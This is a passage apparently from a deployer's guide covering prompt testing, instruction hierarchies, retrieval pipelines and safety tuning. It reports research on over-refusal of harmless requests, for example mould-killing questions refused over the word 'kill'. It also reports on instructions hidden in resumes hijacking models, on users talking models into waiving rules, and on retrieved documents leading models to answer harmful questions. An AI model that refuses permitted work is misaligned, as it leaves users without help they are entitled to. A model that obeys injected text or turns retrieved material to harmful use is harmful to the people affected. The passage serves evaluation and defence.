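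Scores also show how much weight a model gives to each requirement. Removing evidence of database skills from the engineer's resume lowered GPT-OSS's score by about 20 points and DeepSeek's by 4. Removing evidence of automated testing, also a requirement, raised DeepSeek's score by 2 points. If a qualification is mandatory, the organisation should check for it separately and apply the rule in ordinary software. A rubric can help, but it needs testing too. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but they detected missing ones at rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek.

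Roy and colleagues also put 80 Indian names on each resume and found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. In a parallel test with US names, they found 29 significant differences between groups for Nemotron and none for the other models. Scores for individual names could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS gave the same weakened resume 55 with the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 with "Pooja Duraisamy". The researchers picked out such pairs afterwards, so chance may explain them, but a real applicant would receive only one of those scores. The resumes were synthetic, and the audit does not show whether a high score predicts good work.

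### Putting options in order

Asking a model to compare candidates directly introduces another problem, because the order of the resumes affects its choice. All four models in the hiring audit chose the stronger resume more often when it came second in the pair. Nemotron chose it 58% more often and DeepSeek 45% more often. When the stronger resume came first, those two models chose it less than half the time. With four resumes, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last, and its chances fell the nearer it was to the top.

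Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found the opposite preference, with models favouring whoever came first in the list. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The advantage of coming first was as large as any demographic effect in the study, and none of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

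A deployer therefore cannot assume which position in the prompt has the advantage. If the housing office wants a model to choose between two families for a flat, it should run the prompt with the families in each order and send the case to an officer if the answers differ. Scoring each family separately avoids the order problem, but the office then has to set and check a scoring scale.

### Which instruction wins

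*IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for training models to rank the provider's instructions first, then the deployer's, then the user's. Text returned by search or other software tools ranks below all three. The dataset labels the provider's level "system" and the deployer's "developer", but on many platforms the deployer's prompt goes in the system message.

Models are trained to follow the ranking, but they differ widely in how well they do so. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, most of them conflicts. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the configurations obeyed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When text from a tool conflicted with the user's request, they obeyed the user 69.6% of the time. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that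 some of its eight models followed the system message, others favoured the user, and for the rest it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. It tested only rules about format, wording and style, so results for safety rules may differ.

A system prompt has a privileged role, comes first and usually reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) set out to separate these effects. They kept the text of each instruction fixed, changed only how it reached the model, and collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models in the Qwen and gpt-oss families. When two instructions conflicted, the models followed the first 72–95% of the time if both were in one message, but only 23–63% of the time if they were in separate messages.

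When two lines in the system message conflicted, the second took precedence only 11–36% of the time. A correction at the bottom of a long prompt will therefore often fail to override the old rule above it, so the editor has to find the old rule and change it.

Putting an operator's policy in the system message did not reliably make models follow it. When a policy at the start conflicted with later messages, every Qwen model followed the later messages in most cases. In tasks where the model called a tool or wrote a file, models followed the same policy 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the system message (or the developer message on gpt-oss) than when it was labelled text in a user message. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged, so a deployer is unlikely to learn about a contradiction from the replies. The best commercial models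 may do better, but a deployer would need to test its own model to find out.

Evidence on whether firmer wording helps is mixed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which stating the ranking in the prompt helped little, and McCauley and colleagues found that stricter wording helped only some models. Roy and colleagues had more success in their second study. When an unauthorised user asked the models to waive a requirement and shortlist a candidate, they complied about 65% of the time. Rules stating what users could change reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text with special characters reduced it to about 1%. These rules were more specific than a general ranking, which may be why they worked better, although the models and tasks also differed.

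Instructions hidden in the resumes were harder to stop. A warning to treat the resume only as evidence was enough on its own to stop GPT-OSS from following them, but Nemotron still followed them with both the warning and the special marking. The software around the model should therefore control permission to approve exceptions, because it can check who is asking.

### Telling the model who the user is

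Many system prompts describe the audience. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a description has a different effect when it comes from the deployer instead of the user. The study used six commercial models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 50 descriptions covering ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex, gender or sexual orientation. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for describing current systems.

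In the first experiment, each model described each of the 50 groups to each of the 50 audiences, and a classifier rated how negative each description was. For every group, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across audiences. In five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the system prompt named the audience than when the user did. The increase ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B to 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who lacked courage and conviction when the system prompt identified the reader as a nationalist, but gave a neutral description when the user claimed that identity.

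The second experiment asked the models to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. The cases stayed the same whoever was asking. To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which with no ties is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt said the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message said so. Five of the six pairs kept their order and one changed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Rankings generally moved further from the no-audience baseline when the description was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, except with Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the prompts only hinted at identity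 through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further when the hints were in the user's message.

Despite its title, the study does not isolate the effect of position. The system prompt named the user's identity and included an instruction to answer in a way that was true to that identity, while the user's message contained only "I am" followed by the description. The extra instruction could account for much of the slant. Laddha and colleagues kept the wording identical, so their work provides better evidence about position, though they did not study bias.

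The practical risk is the same either way, because a deployer may well write "tailor your answers to" followed by a description of its customers. The housing office should mention a personal characteristic only where its policy depends on that characteristic, as with a newborn and a boiler. If the office describes its tenants, it should run the same cases with and without the description.

### How much exact wording matters

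In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning but different spacing, capitals or separators, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). That figure is a worst case from models several generations old, and the average effects in recent studies are much smaller.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) argues that sensitivity to prompt wording is still a serious problem. In one example, a patient's symptoms pointed to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the prompt used different vocabulary, the model gave the right diagnosis but changed the labels in its structured output, which would break any software that relied on them. When the prompt used a different sentence structure, the model gave the wrong diagnosis. Across 100 trials, though, GPT-3.5's share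 of valid responses fell only from 99% to 96% with new vocabulary and 94% with new structure. The paper also tested Llama 3 and older medical models. Some of its rewordings may have changed the prompt's meaning, since one example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

Li and colleagues found no reliable shift when they tested newer models on reworded dilemmas about people, animals and objects. Another model did the rewording, and two more checked that the meaning was unchanged, which left 262 matched pairs. Across the four models tested, the share of responses that put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and every 95% interval included zero. Some of the intervals were wide, and the one for Jev 1.13 ran from −22 to +10 points, so the test could not rule out a substantial effect.

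Substantive changes had a much clearer effect in the same study. When the researchers inserted a rule into the models' reasoning that people or animals come before property, the share rose by 19 to 38 points.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions made no detectable difference to accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. Sadrieh's results suggest why this happens. Across four models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example.

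The two sides of the dispute are therefore measuring partly different things. A deployer can expect a careful paraphrase to have little effect on average accuracy, but it cannot assume that each tenant will get the same answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate under paraphrase alongside accuracy. The deployer should compare that rate with how often answers change when the same prompt is rerun. It should also treat a role description as a substantive change, because a single line assigning a persona significantly changed one model's accuracy in the pathology study, although paraphrasing had not.

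### Writing, testing and trimming

1. List what the prompt has to achieve, and write test cases for each item before writing the prompt. Include the rare, serious ones.
2. Write the shortest prompt that covers the list. Put one instruction on each line and each exception next to its rule. Keep a separate note of who asked for each line and why.
3. Choose the answer format to suit the next step in the process. If an officer has to compare cases, ask for scores or a rubric, and leave cutoffs and mandatory rules to ordinary software. An instruction to answer only from the documents needs its own tests with retrieval switched on.
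4. Run the unchanged prompt at least twice to find the background flip rate.
5. Reword the prompt in three or four ways without changing its meaning, and reverse the order of any options. Read the answers that change.
6. Try to make the model break each rule, first with a direct request and then with an indirect one. McCauley and colleagues, for instance, banned the word "example" and then had the user ask for "a couple of examples".
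7. Remove one line at a time and rerun the tuning cases.
8. Run the trimmed prompt on the final cases that nobody has looked at, and save the exact text.

Trimming the housing office's prompt might produce these invented results, when a rerun of the full prompt changes 2% of decisions:

| Line | Effect of removing it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a world-class housing expert." | 2% of decisions change, as in a rerun | Delete |
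| "Give the deadline for this household and say why." | Correct deadlines fall from 85% to 73% | Keep |
| "Keep every reply under 30 words." | Correct deadlines rise from 85% to 89%, because replies now include exceptions | Delete, or allow more words |
| "If the tenant smells gas, give the emergency number first." | No change on ordinary enquiries, but 9 of 12 gas cases go wrong | Keep |

If the tests left out the rare cases, the gas line would look useless. Two lines that do the same job will also look useless when the office removes them one at a time, because the remaining one still does the job. The office should delete one and rerun the tests before considering the other. It should also repeat any test that gives a surprising result, in case the result arose by chance. Even small later edits need the same tests, since changes of a few lines have caused public incidents.

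### Signs that a prompt has gone wrong

- A new line has no effect. The likeliest causes are an earlier line that contradicts it and a provider rule that outranks it.
- The same instruction appears several times in increasingly forceful language. Someone has probably been fighting a contradiction elsewhere in the prompt without finding it.
- The answer stays the same when a decisive fact changes. If the tenant's message no longer mentions a newborn, the deadline should change too.
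- The stated reasons do not match the evidence. In the hiring audit's second study, all 93 decisions that an improper request reversed came with a new fault in the justification, compared with 8 of the 2,098 decisions that held.
- The model takes on the user's identity. Some models in the study by Neumann and colleagues began replies with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition", although the prompt had given that identity to the user.
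- The software that reads the model's output starts rejecting it. The answers may still be correct, but the model has changed a label or added a sentence outside the required format.

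## Supplying documents through retrieval

The housing office can use the prompt to instruct the assistant to state the repair deadline, but the model was not trained on the office's repair policy. Retrieval supplies the relevant parts of the policy with each question. When the policy changes, staff replace a document, whereas a fine-tuned model would need more training.

For the thesis *Beyond Technical Optimisation*, Bruinsma (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about retrieval systems for staff in large organisations. Bruinsma concluded that success depended mainly on data quality, governance and how stakeholders were handled, and that practitioners consistently preferred simple systems to complex ones. Much of the experimental evidence is consistent with these findings.

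### Splitting and indexing the documents

The software first splits each document into passages, and the deployer chooses how long they are and where the splits fall. If one passage ends with "Boiler repairs: within three working days" and the next begins "Where a child under one lives in the home, this becomes 24 hours," a search may miss the second passage because it does not mention boilers. A family with a newborn could then get a fluent answer, taken from a real policy, that gives the deadline as three working days instead of 24 hours.

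Longer passages keep exceptions next to their rules, but each one covers more topics and so matches any single question less closely. For a policy document, a sensible start is to cut at clause headings and repeat the heading in every passage. There is little evidence on the best length. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, ran one of the largest recent tests of retrieval, but used only passages of about 1,500 characters, cut at line breaks.

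The software then builds an index. A keyword index records which words occur in which passages. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage, which a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search turns the question into a list as well, and usually compares the two by

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

where *q* and *p* are the lists for the question and the passage. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a passage at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6.

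This score measures how closely a passage matches the topic of the query, not whether the passage is true or still in force. The old and new repair policies will score almost the same because they share most of their words. The deployer therefore has to store each document's date, status and owner in the index, and exclude withdrawn documents before the search runs.

Indexing faults often produce no error message. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe Munin, an assistant that answers questions from a research group's own papers. They warn that if someone changes the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the search keeps running but returns empty or wrong results. Their software also sometimes assigned a paper the identifier of another paper it cited, which produced records that mixed the details of both. An audit of titles flagged 22.4% of user-uploaded records,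 although 30–40% of those flags were wrong. Fischer and colleagues concluded that a substantial share of apparent model failures are really faults in the collection.

### Searching and re-ranking

Keyword search is good at finding exact terms, such as a form number. Embedding search can match "no hot water" to a passage about boiler failure. A hybrid search runs both and merges the two lists, often by scoring each passage 1/(60 + its rank) in each list and adding the two scores. A passage that comes third in both lists scores 0.0317, which ranks it just above one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other, which scores 0.0307.

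The deployer can add two further steps. Query rewriting uses a model to rephrase the question before the search. Re-ranking uses a second model to score each retrieved passage against the question and reorder the passages.

Thakur and colleagues compared these options using a wiki about the game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that could be answered from that version and 300 about features documented only later, for which the right response was to admit not knowing. The table gives averages for 12 models, each of which received five passages per question.

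| Search method | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 65.7% | 59.4% |
| Embedding | 70.6% | 52.2% |
| Hybrid | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| Hybrid with re-ranking | 71.5% | 52.5% |
| Hybrid with query rewriting | 69.4% | 52.5% |
| Hybrid with both | 71.4% | 49.8% |

Adding embedding search to keyword search raised accuracy by about five points, and re-ranking the results of this hybrid search added about one more. Both changes also made models slightly more likely to answer questions they should have declined, probably because a better search finds passages that look more relevant even when none contains the answer. The differences are small for any one model, and only 3 of the 60 model-by-model comparisons with the plain hybrid were statistically significant. An office with a working hybrid search therefore has little reason to add query rewriting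 without testing it first.

Background detail in a question can also cause the search to return the wrong passage. Every question in the test opened with a short story about what the player was doing, and for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions the search returned a passage about the story. When the researchers deleted the stories, correct abstention rose in all ten models, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. Tenants also include background in their messages. A message that mentions a newborn, last winter's complaint and a broken boiler may retrieve the complaints procedure, and the reply will then explain how to complain. Test cases should therefore use the tenant's full message, not just the question in it.

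### Choosing how many passages to pass on

Thakur and colleagues also varied the number of passages for eight models:

| Passages | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 68.2% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 49.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the second and third passages, while abstention fell with each increase in the number of passages in the table. When the assistant receives too few passages, its answers omit exceptions or it reports that it cannot find a policy that exists. It starts answering from unrelated passages when it receives too many.

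Letting the model ask for more searches had a similar effect. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, allowing up to two further rounds lowered correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The extra rounds changed the queries, the amount of text and the instructions all at once, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the drop in correct abstention.

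The choice of model mattered far more than any of these settings. With a single search, Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, while Qwen3-Next 80B abstained on 13.0% of the unanswerable ones. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining correctly.

### When documents help and when they hurt

Supplying documents raised accuracy in some recent tests and lowered it in others:

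| Test | Model | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that draw on two articles | Qwen-3 8B | 22% | 58% |
| *Minecraft* questions | 40 combinations | 24% | 69% |
| Well-known facts | Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 78% |
| Details from biology papers | Qwen3.8-27B | 39% | 21% |

The first row comes from *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026), which used 200 general-knowledge questions. Each question came with its own fixed set of candidate paragraphs, so the search was much easier than in a real document collection.

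*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports the test in the third row. Fasolino prompted the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers if it had no passages, but replied that it lacked the information if it had passages that did not cover the point. Fasolino then supplied passages that were true but off-topic, and the model abstained in all 147 runs. It could have answered most of the questions without the passages, but it followed the instruction to answer only from them.

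The test used one small, compressed model and only 37 distinct questions, so the six-point gap comes from only a few of them. The prompts also differed. A model given no passages cannot follow an instruction to use only passages, so Fasolino had to tell it to answer from its own knowledge. The run in which the model abstained on every question is stronger evidence than the gap, because it used the standard prompt.

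For the fourth row, Fischer and colleagues gave models the five best-matching documents from a collection of papers. These documents contained only abstracts, which often lacked the details needed to answer the questions. Qwen3.8's abstention rate rose from 4% to 50% because it declined to answer when the details were missing. The other two models also did worse with the abstracts than with no documents, although one of them, gpt-oss-20b, mostly failed to produce any final answer.

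One formula covers all four rows:

accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Here *r* is the share of questions for which the right passage reaches the model, *a* is the model's accuracy when it does, and *b* is its accuracy when it does not. A strict instruction to use only the documents pushes *b* towards zero. Retrieval then improves accuracy only if *r* × *a* is higher than the model's accuracy without documents. That accuracy is high for questions about famous football players but close to zero for questions about one council's repair deadlines, where almost any working search will help.

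Fischer and colleagues got much better results when the model could search repeatedly, open whole papers and check passages before answering. Qwen3.8's accuracy rose to 87% with internet access and 66% without it. The first search in this biology test returned abstracts, but the answers were elsewhere in the papers. Extra searches added almost nothing in the *Minecraft* test, where the first search already found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Further searching is therefore worthwhile when *r* is low and the documents contain the answer.

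### Telling the model what to do when the answer is missing

The deployer's last choice in the pipeline is the instruction that accompanies the passages. This instruction can restrict the model to the documents or let it also use its own knowledge, and can tell it when to abstain from answering.

Documents make abstention more likely even when they do not contain the answer. In the *Minecraft* test, which let models use their own knowledge, correct abstention averaged 17.1% with no documents and 56.4% with five passages. For example, a list of every known type of horse armour makes it easier to notice that copper is missing.

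Some models wrongly concluded that anything missing from the documents did not exist. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed, so it would provide none. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and do not count it as abstention, because the model could not know what had been added since the documents were written. Premise denial made up 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions with one search. A housing assistant could similarly tell a tenant that a hardship grant introduced last week does not exist. The prompt could warn that the documents may be out of date, but the study did not test whether this helps.

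A stricter instruction makes a model abstain more often, but some of the answers it withholds would have been good. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on the same questions with different sets of passages. When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered 1% or fewer of the questions whose evidence was missing. But they also answered fewer of the questions that came with good passages, 79.3% instead of 91.7%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

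The office might write: "Take deadlines only from the passages. If none gives the deadline for this household, say so and pass the enquiry to an officer." The model can still use general knowledge for the rest of the reply, such as how to keep a baby warm in the meantime. The office should test the instruction with the right passage, with no passage, and with a related passage that lacks the answer, because using only off-topic passages makes the test too easy.

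### When a document is wrong

An outdated policy is more dangerous than a missing one because it appears to answer the question. Setiawan simulated an outdated policy by taking a correct passage, replacing the answer with a plausible wrong one, and mixing it with four passages that contained no answer. The next table compares how often the models answered from that set, when they should have abstained, with how often they answered when all the passages were sound.

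| Approach | Answered with a wrong passage | Answered with sound passages |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Under the plain abstention rule, 63% of the answers repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. The rule failed because it requires only that the passages contain enough information, and a wrong passage can meet that requirement. Comparing the answer with the model's memory caught far more errors but also rejected many good answers. All three models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and no other passage contradicted the wrong one. Results could differ with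 larger models or conflicting passages.

Chen and colleagues tested larger commercial models on altered documents. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to use the documents unless they conflicted with established facts raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. A five-step procedure raised it to 78.1%. In this procedure, the model gives the documents' answer and its own, identifies the conflicting claim and then chooses an answer. But the same procedure lowered accuracy on unaltered documents from 84.9% to 67.2%. It raised the accuracy of three Claude models on altered documents by 2 to 5 percentage points. Gemini had also generated the altered documents, which may have affected its results.

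These checks work only when the model has already learned the correct information, and it will not have learned a council's repair deadlines. An instruction to override surprising documents could even lead the model to reject the new 24-hour rule if it learned from older web pages that five working days is normal. The office should remove outdated policies from the index rather than rely on the model to spot them.

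### Harmful questions

Retrieval can also make a model more likely to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models, all now old, on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Only 5.3% of the document sets contained harmful answers, and Llama-3-8B's rate was still 7.9% when the documents were safe. With safe documents, the rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o, but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

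In a sample of the unsafe responses, An and colleagues found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to a task that looks like summarising sources. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

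A search engine chose the documents, so the effect of harmful information was hard to separate from the effect of simply adding text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) selected the documents for *RAG-Safety-Bench* themselves. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions and checked how often the response contained the correct harmful answer. The table gives their results for two of the models.

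| Documents supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| One contains the harmful answer | 41.3% | 82.9% |
| On the topic, without the answer | 4.3% | 17.3% |
| Random and safe | 0.3% | 2.3% |

They also had three automatic judges rate whether each response was unsafe. Every model was least safe when the documents contained the answer and safest with random documents, so longer input alone does not explain the problem. Documents on the topic but without the answer raised the unsafe rate for Qwen and slightly for Phi-4, while the other three models' rates stayed near their original levels or fell below them. The 2025 finding about safe documents therefore holds for only some models. A model's safety without documents also did not reliably predict its safety with them, since Qwen was the third safest of the five with no documents and the least safe when the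 documents contained the answer.

A low score with random documents can mean that the model found no answer in them, rather than that it refused to give one. For example, a reply that the passages do not cover bomb-making is not a refusal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore recommend judging refusals with documents that contain the answer, so that refusal is the only explanation if the model does not give it.

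The housing office's own files could cause this problem. Guidance for officers on detecting illegal subletting also shows a subletter what to hide. The office should keep such documents out of the public assistant's index and run its harmful test questions with retrieval switched on. Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

### Error rates in professional research tools

Professionals often use retrieval tools for questions whose answers they cannot easily check, so the most useful figure is how often the tool is wrong when it does answer. For scientific literature, Fischer and colleagues give comparable figures from LitQA2, a set of questions about biology papers:

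| Who or what answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nine human experts | 68% | 26% |
| PaperQA2, an earlier research tool | 66% | 15% |
| Munin with Qwen3.8 and internet access | 87% | 5% |
| Munin with Qwen3.8, own collection only | 66% | 8% |
| Munin with gpt-oss-20b and internet access | 56% | 10% |

The comparison with the older results is inexact because Munin answered only the 199 questions whose source papers were in its collection. Munin's developers also ran the test themselves.

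Fischer and colleagues tested what happens when a source is missing by removing the source papers for 50 questions and turning off internet access. Munin with Qwen3.8 had previously answered 27 of the questions correctly. It now declined 24 of those, answered two correctly and got one wrong. In response to 100 requests about papers that do not exist, it cited no paper from its collection.

Questions that require combining several papers are much harder. Fischer and colleagues cite PaperArena, a benchmark of such questions, where the best system scored 39% and experts with doctoral-level training scored 84%. A tool's low error rate on looking up single facts is therefore weak evidence that its literature reviews are reliable. The same probably applies to a housing assistant that has to combine a repair policy with a tenancy agreement.

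A professional still has to open the cited source, because a citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim or that the model relied on it. An automatic checker could match only 54% of the claims in Munin's Qwen3.8 answers to a passage Munin had retrieved, although this is an underestimate because the checker gave no credit for claims that depended on two passages together. Jain and Vedam cite earlier work in which up to 57% of citations did not reflect what the model had relied on.

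### Telling a retrieval fault from a generation fault

Suppose the assistant tells the tenant with the newborn that the office will repair the boiler within five working days, which was the old policy. The search may have supplied the old document, or the model may have received the current one and failed to use it. These faults need different fixes, and the answer alone does not show which one occurred.

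1. Find the passages that the model received for that answer. The log has to include all of them. An early version of Munin's evaluation left out the passages from two of its tools, and as a result three separate runs wrongly showed that the system's answers were no better grounded than those from a simple search.
2. If the current policy is missing from the passages, look for it in the collection. It may never have been added, a bad cut may have separated the exception from the rule, or the search may have ranked it just below the cutoff.
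3. Give the model the current policy by hand, and keep the question, prompt and settings the same. Run it several times. If the answers are now right, the fault was in retrieval. If they are still wrong, it lies in generation.
4. Change the passages one at a time and see whether the answer follows. Jain and Vedam did this systematically. Removing a key passage cut correctness from 58.5% to 28.5%, and replacing it with a passage on a related topic that did not support the answer cut it to 27%. Adding a second copy made no difference.

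The office might get these invented results from ten runs of each test:

| Passages supplied | Replies |
|---|---|
| As the search returned them: the old policy only | "Five working days" in all ten |
| The current policy only | "24 hours" in all ten |
| Both policies | "24 hours" in four, "five working days" in six |
| Neither | "I can't find the policy" in all ten |

The model reads the current policy correctly and does not invent a deadline without it, so this is a retrieval fault. The third row shows that when the office adds the new policy to the index, it also has to remove the old one, because the two passages don't indicate which is in force. If the answer in the second row had been "five working days", the office would instead have looked for an old deadline in the system prompt or for an adapter trained on outdated replies.

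Removing one document may not fix the answer if another contains the same information. In seven of the 51 questions where Jain and Vedam could remove two supporting passages, the answer became wrong only when both were removed. The office should search the whole index for "five working days", including newsletters and old FAQs, and then run the boiler question again.

Applied to a whole test set, the formula given earlier shows whether accuracy would gain more from a better search or from better use of the passages it finds. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 80% of enquiries, and the assistant answers correctly 95% of the time with that passage and 10% of the time without it. Its accuracy is then 78%. If it always answered correctly when given the right passage, accuracy would rise only to 82%. If instead the search found the right passage 95% of the time, accuracy would rise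 to about 91%. The *Minecraft* test had the opposite problem. The right passage was missing for only 9% of the answerable questions, but models lost about 31% of the marks, so they made most of their errors when the search had found the right passage.

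## Choosing safety tuning and output filters

Even when the search finds the right policy, the tenant with the broken boiler may not get an answer. A legal-advice filter could block the reply, as in the opening example, or the model could refuse because its provider trained it to decline such requests. The tenant sees much the same message either way. The office needs to know which happened, because it can adjust its own filter in minutes but usually can't change the provider's training.

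### How safety tuning works

A model fresh from its first round of training simply continues text, and it may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Providers change this with further training, and usually combine several methods:

- **Demonstrations.** People, or another model, write example conversations with good replies, including refusals. Training makes each token of those replies more probable.
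- **Preferences.** Raters choose the better of two replies, and a second model learns to predict their choices as a score. Training then favours replies with high scores.
- **Written principles.** The provider sets out how the model should behave and why. A model can use this text to draft, grade or rewrite the training replies, or it can train directly on documents that discuss the principles.

Training a model on documents about principles can change what it later learns from examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on such documents before giving them the usual examples. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents. A list of the requests a model learned to refuse would therefore not be enough to predict how it will treat a new request.

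### What a deployer can choose

A filter that is a trained classifier typically scores each text for categories such as violence or self-harm, and the software blocks the text if a score passes a threshold. The deployer can change that threshold and log every score. Safety tuning is part of the model's weights, so it has no threshold to adjust. But tuning can produce a better answer, such as general safety information in place of dangerous instructions, whereas most filters can only block. Ansari points out that later fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behaviour, while controls outside the model can survive.

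The choice of model probably matters most. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, with the same short system prompt. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. A low rate was not always good, because three of the models refused only one attempt in 75 on a separate set of 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse.

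Some filters belong to the provider or the cloud platform, and the deployer may be unable to remove them. When Anthropic's four models refused those 15 prompts, every refusal came back as a content-filter block. On the main prompts, 99.8% of their refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that the refusals came from standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning.

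Changing the system prompt can help show where refusals come from. In a smaller test with 36 prompts and four alternative system prompts, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. If an office gets the same refusals however it words the system prompt, an upstream filter may be causing them.

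A deployer that has the model's weights, or whose provider offers a tuning service, can also do its own safety tuning. It then faces the same problem as the provider of reducing harmful answers without making the model refuse harmless requests.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal can come from the training examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and that training a model to refuse the whole request turns both the harmful and the harmless wording into triggers for refusal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gives the word "kill" as an example. A tenant's question about how to kill the mould in a bathroom uses the same verb, and perhaps the same sentence pattern, as a request the model should refuse.

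The standard wording of refusals may make this worse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each training refusal into a statement that the model won't help and a reason, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. A model trained on thousands of different requests followed by the same opening can learn to produce that opening in response to shallow cues.

Safer models have tended to refuse more harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Weidener and colleagues cite OR-Bench, an earlier test of 32 models that found this pattern. Safety tuning does not always increase over-refusal, though. The training method in *Addition by Subtraction* increased it slightly in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, but left it unchanged or slightly reduced it in the others.

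A refusal rate alone therefore says little about how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The prompts in *RefusalBench* came in matched sets of three, which asked for the same kind of work on a benign human protein, a borderline target and a high-risk one, such as a toxin. This allowed the researchers to calculate

*J* = refusal rate on high-risk prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

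A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts, so it must have refused more than 80% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting high-risk prompts, so an upgrade can evidently make a model refuse more without making it safer.

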